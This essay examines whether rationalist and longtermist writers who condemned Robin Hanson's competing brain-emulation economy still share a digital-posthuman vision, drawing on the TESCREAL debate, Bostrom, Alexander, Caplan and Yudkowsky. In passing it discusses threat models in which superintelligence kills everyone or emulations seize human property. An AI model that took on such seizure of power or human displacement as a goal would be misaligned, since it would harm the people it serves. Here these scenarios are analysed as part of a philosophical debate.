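# Does Warning Against a Digital Future Still Make It a Shared Imaginary?

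## What is the dispute?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. Many people who worried about these dangers before the subject became mainstream came from two overlapping communities. Rationalists, who gathered around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, study how people can reason better. Longtermists hold that how our actions affect the far future is among the most important considerations in ethics. Some critics say that AI safety advocates share digital posthumanity as their vision of what should come after us. In this future, the main inhabitants are software minds, either uploaded humans or artificial successors. Defenders reply that rationalist and longtermist writers have condemned well-known futures of this kind, in particular a world of competing brain emulations. The critics can answer that these writers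 still treat digital posthumanity as likely and as the main thing at stake, so its believers set the terms of the debate.

### Ems and their wages

A brain emulation, or em, is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as its original would. Engineers would make one by scanning a brain in microscopic detail and running a model with the same connections on a computer. If the model turned inputs into outputs just as the brain did, the em would have its original's memories, skills and temperament. Ems remain hypothetical. In *Book Review: Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and rationalist blogger Scott Alexander (2016) pointed out that researchers had mostly failed to simulate even a nematode, a primitive worm with very few neurons.

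Anyone with an em's file and spare hardware can copy the em, and this alone is enough to disrupt the labour market. The copy starts with the same memories and habits, then develops separately.

Suppose an hour of computer hardware, including power and cooling, costs 1 dollar, and an hour of an em's work sells for 20. Anyone who makes another copy gains 19 dollars an hour, so others make copies too. The new workers compete for jobs, and the price of an hour's work drops, say to 10 dollars. Another copy still earns 9 dollars an hour more than it costs, so the copying continues, and the price drops to 5 dollars and then to 2. The gain disappears only when the price nears 1 dollar. Human wages have long been an exception because raising and training a worker takes years.

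The economist Robin Hanson described such an economy in more detail than anyone else in *The Age of Em* (2016). He estimates that by the time ems of about a thousand different people compete for jobs and engineers have found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages fall to roughly four times the cost of hardware and utilities or less. With the invented figures above, an em would earn at most about 4 dollars an hour. The reasoning goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans but thinks it applies once people can copy minds like software.

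Talent does little to protect an em's pay. A brilliant lawyer costs no more to copy than a janitor, so Hanson, in a passage Caplan quotes, expects most of the pay gap between them to close and employers to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

All of this depends on competition. Enough ems must be willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, they must not band together to keep wages up, and governments must not restrict copying. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent the outcome, but thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage. In a competitive em world, no such limits exist, so people copy ems freely and the ems compete until most of them earn only the cost of running them.

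### A forecast without alarm

In Hanson's scenario, the ems live in a few dense, hot cities and spend most of their time in virtual reality. They work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. Much of the work is done by "spurs", copies made at the start of the workday that end or retire when it is over. The world economy doubles every few weeks, and the era may last only a year or two of calendar time, though fast-running ems experience thousands of years in it. Humans can no longer earn wages. Those who own part of the em economy grow rich, but everyone else is "likely to starve", according to a passage from the book quoted in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017).

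Hanson does not call this a nightmare, though many readers would. His stated method is "to focus first on expectations, rather than on hopes or fears", which means asking what will probably happen if nobody makes a special effort to stop it. When he turns to readers' fears, he mostly tries to calm them. He points out that almost all humans lived on near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a poor em need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), was unpersuaded. He asked whether middle-class parents would feel better about a child destined for subsistence wages if they heard that almost every animal in history had shared that fate. He also asked why an em's creators would not use the threat of pain to make the em work.

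Hanson was not strictly neutral either. He judges that the em world "does well" by the standards people usually apply to distant futures, and by utilitarian standards too, since so many creatures in it would find their lives worth living. Baum, who works on catastrophic risk and does not lead a side in this dispute, calls the book "pro-em" and cites its proposal to subsidize technologies that would bring the em era sooner. Other writers who attacked the em world were therefore attacking a future that an able advocate had described as likely enough to plan for and, on balance, good. However, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied to Alexander that the scenario's likelihood and value were side topics on which he claimed less expertise.

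### Charge, defence and rejoinder

The critics' best-known label is TESCREAL, which the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined in 2023. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, expands the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and Gebru argue that these seven ideologies overlap and together drive the race to build AI with general, human-like abilities. Torres sees the core of the bundle as transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of body, mind and lifespan.

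Torres also extends the charge to people who want that race stopped. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, would kill everyone on Earth. Torres replies in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that the two men oppose ASI only until someone can control it, and still hope that digital posthumans will then fill the universe. In an interview for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres compared the fight between people who fear AI and people who want it built fast to a family dispute, vicious but among people who share almost everything else. The philosopher Seth Lazar told the same outlet that the TESCREAL framework is highly polemical and ignores strands of AI's history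 that do not fit it.

One reply from defenders is that the seven beliefs grouped as TESCREAL are only loosely connected. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all seven, when it is not unusual for an effective altruist (someone who tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible) to worry about advanced AI but reject transhumanism.

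A pointed reply is that rationalist and longtermist writers have condemned competitive em worlds in print. These texts include Alexander's review, which points out that *Brave New World* also had full employment and plenty of food, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, cites Bostrom's essay for futures in which posthumans survive but whatever gives humanity its value disappears.

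These writers were rejecting a digital future described by someone from their own circles. Alexander wrote that Hanson had influenced his thinking more than almost anyone else he had read. Gleiberman (2023), one of the critics, lists Hanson in *Effective Altruism* beside Yudkowsky and Bostrom among the thinkers around whom the founders of effective altruism first gathered. Alexander and the others objected to Hanson's future years before the word TESCREAL existed, so they cannot have been defending themselves against Torres and Gebru. If the charge is that people in these circles welcome any future full of software minds, their objections are good evidence against it.

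The critics' reply is that all this is true but doesn't help much, because anyone who condemns a competitive em world is still arguing about which digital future to have. This reply combines points from several critics who were writing about transhumanism and warnings of human extinction, and whose main target was not the literature on ems.

Gleiberman argues that transhumanists turned from optimism to warnings while still advocating the same technologies. She calls this tactic "inoculation", meaning that promoters admit a project's flaws early to protect it from attack. In her account, talk of catastrophe helped a transhumanist "sociotechnical imaginary", roughly a shared public vision of a future that technology can deliver, gain priority on research and policy agendas. Part of her evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to focus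 on safety and fairness if they wanted public support.

That document shows what one transhumanist recommended. It is weak evidence about the sincerity of Alexander or Bostrom, who had their own reasons for disliking em worlds. But the rejoinder does not depend on bad faith, because a writer who is sincerely horrified by a world of ems may keep readers' attention on software minds just as well as one who is pretending.

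Apolline Taillandier's *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* counts "catastrophist warnings" as well as utopias among the ways transhumanists imagine the posthuman, which supports the idea that a warning can belong to the vision it warns about. But her *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) complicates the critics' charge, because it finds three distinct conceptions of the posthuman future where they describe one. Sandberg, a sympathetic reader of Hanson, shared some of the critics' unease. He thinks one can make a fairly strong case that ems are plausible, but he said that Hanson had spent too little effort making it. The book therefore looked to him a bit like "if-then ethics", the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's term for assuming something outrageous and then working out what follows.

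### The horizon

The rejoinder's target is a writer's horizon, the range of futures the writer treats as real possibilities before judging any of them good or bad. Two people can share a horizon without noticing it, even if they disagree about every future within it.

Brennan, although a defender, gives a clear example. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay have blood on their hands. But Brennan concedes that their quarrel depends on shared assumptions, including that human minds are not special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who would strike a medieval peasant as agreeing on a great deal, starting with the idea that citizens should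 choose their leaders by voting.

The comparison helps both sides. It supports most of the rejoinder, because an outsider can see assumptions that the people arguing no longer notice. But nobody concludes from it that Republicans and Democrats want the same country. Brennan complains that Torres conflates what people believe with the premises of the conversations they take part in, and people can join a conversation without accepting its premises. Caplan, for example, granted Hanson's technology for the sake of argument, wrote a ten-point critique of the book, and ended by saying that he hoped the age of em would come but thought it "astronomically unlikely".

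Caplan's position is a useful one to keep in mind, because it reverses the one the critics attribute to the opponents of em worlds. He welcomes the future and does not expect it; they are supposed to expect it and not welcome it. Wanting and expecting are separate matters, and the critics' charge contains both, along with three further claims:

- **Endorsement:** AI safety advocates want digital posthumanity.
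- **Likelihood:** they expect it, or treat it as likely.
- **Stakes:** they take it to be what chiefly matters about the future.
- **Exclusion:** their arguments push other futures and other concerns out of view.
- **Effect:** their arguments, warnings included, help to bring the digital future about.

A text that condemns em worlds is most directly evidence about whether its writer endorses them, and even then the writer may loathe Hanson's version of digital posthumanity and long for another. The remaining claims are harder to check against a denunciation, because people rarely state what they take for granted. Hanson is unusually explicit about likelihood. He put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and to at least 10 percent without that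 condition. A reader can check the charge against figures like these, but most writing about the future contains only fears, hopes and arguments. What evidence could show that a writer who condemns a digital future does not also take it for granted?

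## What did opponents of competitive emulation worlds accept and reject?

Bostrom and Alexander wrote the main texts against competitive em worlds, and the passages around their condemnations show many of their assumptions. Neither disputes that a computer could run a mind, but both disagree with Hanson about what competition would do to such minds. Caplan disputes much more, including whether ems would matter morally at all.

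Bostrom and Alexander both sort possible futures by who is in control. In a "multipolar" future, many agents compete and none can restrain the rest, as in Hanson's em economy. In a "singleton", one decision-maker holds power over the whole world.

### What competition would do to minds

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues on evolutionary grounds that beings that devote everything to surviving and copying themselves may crowd out beings that devote something to joy or art. It proposes a singleton as the remedy. Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* calls such outcomes "axiological existential threats" ("axiological" means concerning value).

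Ten years later Bostrom wrote about em workers in particular. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that the blog Qualia Computing reposted in 2017, he supposes that conscious ems do maximally efficient work and asks whether they would enjoy it. He warns readers not to answer by imagining themselves working forever without their families. Most living people call themselves quite or very happy in surveys, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but this doesn't settle the question either, because an em's mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. Owners who wanted the highest return would give their ems whichever mood got the most work done.

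Nobody knows which mood would make ems most productive. Happiness may have helped our ancestors and might help ems too, though Bostrom points out that what suited hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not suit modified minds in virtual reality. Cheerfulness may also have evolved partly to show others that one was healthy and well liked. In that case humans are more cheerful than their work requires, and employers might do best with sullen, anxious workers who fixate on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine running on a steep treadmill with more than 49 years to go until the next break, which will also be death. But if joyful eagerness turned out to be the most productive state, he thinks the em economy "could be quite paradisiacal".

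Bostrom therefore objects to letting profit decide what minds are like, but leaves open how bad the result would be. He adds in a footnote that even a world of constantly contented workers might be deeply objectionable on other grounds. The worst outcome he considers comes later, when competing firms have modified the ems so heavily, or replaced them with such alien designs, that nobody doing the work is conscious. In *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander quotes the book's image of this society as "A Disneyland with no children", full of economic miracles "with nobody there to benefit."

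Alexander was less guarded than Bostrom. He wrote in the same post that he tended to think Hanson was crazy for taking a milder view of this future, and that he had told Hanson so. He was "pretty sure" that brutal competition among minds able to edit themselves and each other must eliminate whatever gives no advantage, including love, family, art and hobbies.

In another essay that year, Alexander called the pressure behind such losses Moloch. In one of his examples, rats on an island have time for art while food is plentiful. Once the island fills up, a sect that gives up art to look for food loses fewer of its young, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander thinks people have escaped a population explosion partly because a woman can have only one baby every nine months, a limit that doesn't apply to software.

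His *Book Review* describes a mechanism that is missing from the rat example. Hanson had suggested that ems might accept small changes to their minds, such as a weaker sex drive. Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that he could already do that with enough Paxil, an antidepressant, and expected it to happen about ten minutes into the age of em. Two other changes worried him more. Employers could apply a simulated stimulant to selected parts of an em's brain, and side effects would hardly deter them because they could restore a damaged em from a backup. An em on this drug might be unable to let its mind wander. Employers might also control an em's reward centre. Hanson expected little slavery in the em world, since free workers are more productive and would earn only subsistence wages anyway. Alexander answered that a slave is still better off than a worker whose pleasure somebody else can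 turn on and off.

Alexander thought ems like these would be well on the way to the Ascended Economy, an idea he drew from reading the philosopher Nick Land. He asked readers to picture a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the chain a mother drives her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with software, each time for a sound business reason. Software then replaces the investors and customers too, until firms run by algorithms trade only with one another. Alexander saw "almost no interesting difference" between this economy and an em world in which employers made full use of the changes he described.

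Alexander conceded that utilitarians would struggle to object to the emulation world, since everyone in it might be happy if employers copied only people who love to work eighteen hours a day. Hanson had advised readers to look at the era from its residents' point of view before deciding to fight it. Alexander said it infuriated him when people approved in advance of whatever their descendants would come to value, and he asked whether he could defend his own values simply because they were his, even if they were "provincial and arbitrary".

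### The odds

Hanson's confidence was at least 30 percent if his key assumptions hold and at least 10 percent without that condition. Both figures are minimums, and he was counting situations that his analysis would help with, which is a looser test than a forecast coming true. Dividing 10 by 30 would show that he gave his assumptions a one-in-three chance only if both figures were exact and the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed.

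In his preface to the revised 2018 paperback, which he posted on Overcoming Bias as *Age of Em Paperback*, he used a stricter test. He claimed at least a 5 percent chance that something like ems will be the first human-level machine intelligence and that his account of what follows is mostly right. Because this claim requires more to be true, the lower number doesn't show that he had lost confidence. It also fits his argument for writing the book, which was that if the future deserves twenty books, a scenario with a 5 percent chance deserves one of them.

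Alexander thought Hanson was wrong to expect ems before human-level AI. Hanson put ems roughly a century away and human-level AI much later, because AI experts he had asked informally said they had seen only 5 to 10 percent of the necessary progress in twenty years. At the lower rate, all of the progress would take 400 years. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in under fifty years, and as far as he could tell had not asked a single neuroscientist when ems might arrive. He also thought the history of technology counted against ems coming first. Engineers built cars without first making artificial muscle, and the Wright brothers' plane did not flap its wings, so he saw no reason to expect people to copy the brain before building an intelligence of their own design.

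Later in the review, he called the book "fascinating, engaging, and probably wrong", and he expected AI that would be "totally inhuman". He had written in 2014 that he found singletons more likely than multipolar futures, although he thought many possible futures led to the competitive one. Soon after the review, he published a longer post about the ascended economy and doubted that it would come about either. He expected a superintelligence to transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

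Alexander condemned Hanson's future while betting against it, which answers part of the charge that opponents of em worlds treat them as likely. However, he was betting on a different kind of machine, so the critics can still say that artificial minds dominated the futures he expected. Bostrom's expectations are less clear. His passage on em workers gives no probability for a multipolar future, and he says only that "we do not know that it is not so" about his gloomiest guess at their moods. A person could accept that reason for caution while thinking ems improbable.

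### How much did Alexander concede?

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson welcomed Alexander's review of his book and wrote that Alexander "accepts pretty much all its claims within its main focus", meaning what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change. That left only the side topics of likelihood and value to dispute.

Hanson was claiming too much, because he and Alexander disagreed about what would happen once cheap ems existed. Hanson's ems fall in love, form clans and go on vacations, while Alexander expected employers to leave them "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". Hanson argued the point in the same reply. He wrote that workers who take breaks get more done, and that this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities, love and sex help people maintain relationships, and workers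 who attend only to their task often lose out to colleagues who are better at office politics. Hanson thought employers would do better to repair and repurpose such habits than to start from scratch.

All of Hanson's evidence comes from unedited human brains, so it gives little indication of what an employer could achieve by editing them. A commenter pointed out that the incentive to edit would be strong. If researchers produced an em that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power, they could charge 5 percent of its wages as a licence fee and it would still displace its rivals. Hanson did limit his claim to the early em era and said he offered no long-term assurances. Bostrom and Alexander were thinking about longer periods, so part of the disagreement may be about timing.

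Hanson teased Alexander for seeing worth only in leisure. Alexander had a demanding full-time job and still wrote long, careful essays, and Hanson thought an em economy would want many copies of him, "pretty much just as he is". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that hard work makes a life worthless, but Alexander's complaint was about workers who could think only of the task, or whose wants somebody else controlled. Neither description fits a psychiatrist who writes essays in his spare time. Hanson later cited him in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* as an example of the "deep terror" that many non-economists feel about future competition.

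### Caplan's wider disagreement

Caplan granted the technology but attacked what Hanson inferred from it. In his main critique for Econlib, he argued that employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson predicted how ems would behave from how humans usually behave, so if Caplan is right about who gets copied, this method fails for much of the book.

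In *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked Caplan to rank him against tenured social scientists given the same task. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that Hanson belonged in at least the 99th percentile for the number of his forecasts and around the 20th for their accuracy. He wrote that if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90 percent of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong.

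Caplan was just as sceptical about growth. Hanson noted that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in 33 days. Hanson used this and a comparison with earlier economic eras to estimate that the economy would double every month. Caplan replied that shortages of land and natural resources, or something as simple as zoning, could slow it down. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present annual growth rate.

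Caplan also thought that humans in Hanson's scenario were in more danger than Hanson admitted. Suppose each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property. Ems run so fast that about a hundred generations could pass in a calendar year, and the chance that all of them leave humans alone is 0.995 to the hundredth power, or roughly 60 percent. Humans would then face about a 40 percent risk of losing everything within a year. Caplan used this calculation to show what Hanson's scenario implied. He did not expect the outcome himself, since he thought docile, robot-like ems would pose no threat.

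The deepest disagreement was over whether ems count as people. Hanson had told readers that his book was about the lives of their "descendants", meaning ems. Caplan answered that almost everyone would take the word to mean biological humans. In a ten-point summary for Econlib (2016), he wrote that a really neutral author would have given biological humans about half the book, and estimated that Hanson gave them more like 2 percent. He also asked why "mere simulations" would be conscious. If they are not, he said, Hanson's scenario is very bright, because humans would own the machines and enjoy immense prosperity. In an exchange reproduced on Econlib (2016), Hanson dismissed the charge of bias as a complaint about language and emphasis.

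Caplan then asked him to rate three futures from 0, for hell, to 10, for paradise. Hanson's answers appeared on Econlib (2016):

| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| Civilization reaches the em stage | 5 |
| Civilization reaches the em stage, and biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan was appalled, and wrote that the extinction of humanity would be the worst thing that ever happened and that an infinite population of ems would do nothing to make up for it. In the comments, Hanson replied that a drop of 0.1 is an enormous harm if the total value of the future is enormous, and that it was strange to deny minds moral worth because of the atoms they were made of. The ratings show more of what Hanson wanted than the book does. He preferred an em world to a future without AI, mainly because it gave civilization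 a decent chance of continuing further.

### The futures they preferred

Caplan hoped that an age of em would make biological humans rich through the labour of machines he doubted were conscious. He expected AI to be important but did not value ems for their own sake. Of the writers here, he is the clearest case of someone who discussed a digital future at length without sharing its believers' ethics.

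Bostrom hoped for something beyond present humanity. In the passage on em workers, he counts "having failed to create something better" as an enormous cost of a bad outcome. He wanted somebody to be able to intervene if things went wrong, and perhaps wanted ems to be able to choose death if their lives became permanently worse than not existing. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, he also allows that the AIs in such a world might deserve moral consideration, in which case their wellbeing could matter more than that of the relatively few humans.

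Elsewhere Bostrom was openly enthusiastic about posthuman life. On his website, he summarizes his paper *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* as arguing that "some posthuman modes of being would be extremely worthwhile". His *Letter from Utopia* (2010) is addressed to a present-day human by one of that person's possible future selves, who says: "I hope you will become me." Bostrom does not say in either passage that posthumans must be software, and a much-enhanced biological person could fit both. On this evidence, he opposed one posthuman world but hoped for a better one, and his remark about a paradisiacal em economy shows that he would not reject a good future because it was digital.

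In his 2014 essay on Moloch, Alexander called himself a transhumanist and argued that the only lasting escape from ruinous competition was to put a superintelligence with human values in charge of the universe. Torres describes Yudkowsky and Soares as opposing superintelligence only until someone can control it, and this part of the description fits Alexander well. He was much less definite about who would live under the superintelligence's protection. He wanted humans to be in charge, or failing that, something that respected humans or at least got along with them.

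He also did not think that only biological creatures could matter. In the post about Bostrom's Disneyland, he saw a faint hope that new life, perhaps even conscious life, might evolve from patterns in a mindless economy, though he warned readers that the post descended into "total crackpottery".

Alexander comes closest to ranking the alternatives at the end of *Book Review*. He imagines an ascended economy that has no conscious thoughts, or only permanently contented ones, and that leaves ordinary humans alone. They live comfortably on their investments in "weird Amish-style enclaves". He calls this "slightly worse than a Friendly AI scenario", meaning one in which a superintelligence shares human values, and much better than we have any right to expect. He finds this future tolerable because people who never uploaded survive in it, which suggests that he doesn't mainly want the universe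 to fill with digital minds.

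## What do critics say opponents and enthusiasts share?

Torres built the critics' case on the quarrel over superintelligence, which is louder than the one over ems. Some people want to halt the race to build it, while others, called accelerationists, want to speed it up. Torres calls this a family dispute because both camps hope for much the same future.

### The family dispute

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within a week. Journalists described the episode as a fight between accelerationists and effective altruists who wanted to slow AI development. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres agreed that the camps differ about danger. Accelerationists see little or no risk of catastrophe from advanced AI and want governments to leave it alone. Longtermists fear that a badly designed AI would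 kill everyone. They want governments to intervene so that researchers have time to solve "alignment", the problem of making an AI's goals match human values.

Torres also found a difference in ultimate aims. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement, wants civilization to capture and use as much energy as it can. Longtermists want to maximize value, which might mean the total amount of pleasant experience in the universe. Torres granted that these differences are "not trivial" but thought the similarities far outnumbered them.

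Both camps want our descendants to settle space in enormous numbers. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote that if future people live well enough, a civilization twice as large is twice as good. E/acc writers also call for interstellar travel and population growth. Both use the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they can harness the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Verdon wants humanity to climb it, and the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord proposed adding a level for the whole universe. Neither camp insists that our descendants be biological, but both want them to be conscious.

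Some of Torres's best evidence comes from what people in the safety camp say about themselves. Someone asked on Twitter whether there was a kind of e/acc that made exceptions for nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered that the word for that was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc" about everything except attempts to build human-level AI.

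Torres asks readers to picture a map of ideologies five feet across, with the two camps about an inch apart and both some three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers. These distances depend on what the map measures. The camps may well be an inch apart in what they hope for in the very distant future, but a map of what governments should do about superintelligence now would put Yudkowsky at the opposite edge from Verdon and quite close to Torres, who also wants to halt the race.

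Critics also argue that these hopes harm other people. Gebru and Torres made this argument in a 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarizes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They call the utopia and the apocalypse that people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad human-level abilities, "two sides of the same coin". A company that promises to protect humanity from a future catastrophe can present itself as a safety organization while releasing unsafe products and avoiding blame for them. Gebru and Torres add that the largest systems consume vast resources and that the damage falls mostly on marginalized groups.

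The critics also make a good engineering argument against AGI that does not depend on anyone's vision of the future, including transhumanism. Engineers can test a product built for a stated purpose, but they cannot design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything.

### Yudkowsky and Verdon

In 2026 Torres compared a leading figure from each camp: Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down all research aimed at ASI, and Verdon, who wants ASI as soon as possible. According to Torres, both men want ASI eventually, want posthuman successors to colonize the universe, and accept that our species will disappear. The only significant difference Torres sees is that Yudkowsky wants ASI to share our values, so that people like him can live on in the utopia, and therefore wants researchers to solve alignment first.

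Yudkowsky confirms much of this in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page he wrote with Soares for their book's website. He says that both men would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and that they "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures". He also recalls spending several years as an accelerationist before he recognized that alignment would take separate work.

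Torres, reviewing the book for Truthdig, accuses the two men of hiding these hopes from their readers. Torres quotes a passage in which they say that humanity could still decide not to build ASI, and contrasts it with a 2024 MIRI report that calls never building it tragic. A reader of the printed book might well miss these hopes, but the two men express them openly on the book's website. Torres also says that they want ASI as soon as possible once it is safe, but on the website they give no schedule and recommend "taking the time to do the job properly".

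Yudkowsky was more specific in a 2023 question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, published in *Transcript*. A host asked him to imagine that humanity was still alive in a hundred years and explain how it had survived. Yudkowsky predicted that somebody would have solved alignment. He then clearly endorsed digital posthumanity, describing the happy future as "beings of light having lots of fun" inside a network of computers powered by the Sun.

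He also doubted whether ordinary humans should continue, and questioned whether it would be ethical to have human children when people could have transhuman children instead. He suggested that people might be sentimental enough to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep the planet as a park.

Torres wrote in 2026 that Yudkowsky suggests wiping humans off the Earth, which is harsher than what Yudkowsky said. In the same answer, Yudkowsky predicted that if humans are alive at all, the superintelligences "are being quite nice to them". He also saw a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. He did not say where the humans would go, but nothing in his answer suggests killing them. Torres is right that he imagined a future in which our species might dwindle. If nobody had ordinary children, the only biological humans left would be those who had chosen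 to stay as they were.

In the Truthdig review, Torres quotes Yudkowsky but omits two remarks that bear on whether AI safety advocates share one vision. Yudkowsky said he had friends who "disagree with me so much about this point", meaning whether humans in their present form should be around. He also said that the happy future he described had always been the point for everyone who had been in the field a long time, then corrected himself: "Maybe not literally everyone, but like, the whole old crew." Torres stops quoting just before the correction and takes Yudkowsky to mean everyone in the AI safety camp. Yudkowsky's full answer is good evidence about what the field's founders hoped for, but much weaker evidence about people who joined later.

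The review also quotes Yudkowsky telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind being replaced by a better organism but worried that the replacement would not be better. He told the podcaster Daniel Faggella that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to create godlike superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He added that we do not face this choice. Torres reports this caveat but says Yudkowsky would happily make the trade.

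Yudkowsky's remark to Faggella shows that, if he had to choose, he would put a universe of happy superintelligences above the survival of our species. It does not show that he plans such a sacrifice or thinks it would work. He also does not want to go straight to ASI. Faggella subtitled the interview, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, "Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway", which suggests a route through enhanced humans.

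Verdon's views are also more complicated than Torres suggests. He told the physicist Steve Hsu that he wanted a "symbiotic outcome" between people and machines, and he hoped AI would help humans become more intelligent and live longer. He expected some people to merge with machines and some machines to exist independently of humans. He thought people who stayed biological and unchanged would gradually become less fit and die out. Verdon was "at peace with all these paths happening", because he thought nobody could prevent them.

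Yudkowsky and Verdon disagree about what makes a future good, as well as about timing. Verdon told Hsu that the capture of free energy, meaning energy available to do work, is a better measure of civilization's progress than pleasure and suffering. When rationalists ask why he wants to maximize suffering, he answers that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. Yudkowsky, by contrast, cares whether the minds of the future are having fun. By Verdon's measure, a galaxy of miserable workers would do as well as a galaxy of happy ones if it captured the same amount of energy and lasted as long. Bostrom and Alexander objected to competitive em worlds partly because competition might produce miserable workers, so they would disagree with Verdon even if researchers had solved alignment.

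Torres can reply that this is still a disagreement about which posthumans should inherit the universe. This reply is fair if the charge is that both men want posthumans, but it does not show that they want the same ones.

### Who counts as a TESCREAList?

Torres said in 2026 that to count as a TESCREAList, a person must believe that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. These posthumans could be ASIs that replace us or radically altered versions of ourselves. Torres calls this belief a "posthuman eschatology", after the theological term for beliefs about humanity's final destiny, but allows that Gebru may interpret the TESCREAList label differently.

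By Torres's test, a TESCREAList must believe that we ought to create posthumans. Someone who thinks ems will probably arrive but dreads the prospect does not meet it, and neither does someone who expects ASI to kill everyone and wishes that nobody would ever build it. But both may spend their careers writing about artificial minds, and the critics' rejoinder is aimed at people who do that, whatever they hope for. The charge about horizons therefore covers more people than Torres's definition does, and critics cannot establish it by showing that someone belongs to the TESCREAL movement.

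The test also affects what Torres can claim about the movement. Torres says that all TESCREALists share more or less the same vision of a posthuman paradise among the stars that ASI will make possible. Part of this is true by definition, because Torres does not count anyone who lacks the hope for posthumans. But Torres needs evidence to show how many AI safety advocates have that hope. Yudkowsky does, and Alexander and Bostrom very probably do too. Brennan describes effective altruists who do not, because they worry about AI but reject transhumanism. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist but cites no survey, and plenty of people there have nothing to do with AI safety.

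The posthumans in Torres's test need not be digital. Torres describes an imaginary Silicon Valley party whose guests are based on real people. One guest does not want to become an upload and hopes ASI will turn him into an immortal biological posthuman. He still passes the test, so a TESCREAList may not want a future made up mainly of software minds.

### What Brennan and Lazar answer

Brennan told Religion News Service that the two camps have "an important disagreement" about what AI will do. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects it to change the world as the internet did. Many safety advocates think it could either kill everyone or build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around the Sun, where people would live as immortals with everything they need. This difference is a good reason not to group Andreessen with the safety advocates.

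But if Brennan is right, the people who warn about AI picture a far more cosmic future than Andreessen does, which is much of what the critics said about them. Brennan's reply is also less useful against the comparison with Verdon, who told Hsu that he expects machines to live someday in a halo of computers around the Sun.

Brennan also objects to calling Yudkowsky pro-extinction and describes him as "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". In the Truthdig review, Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction.

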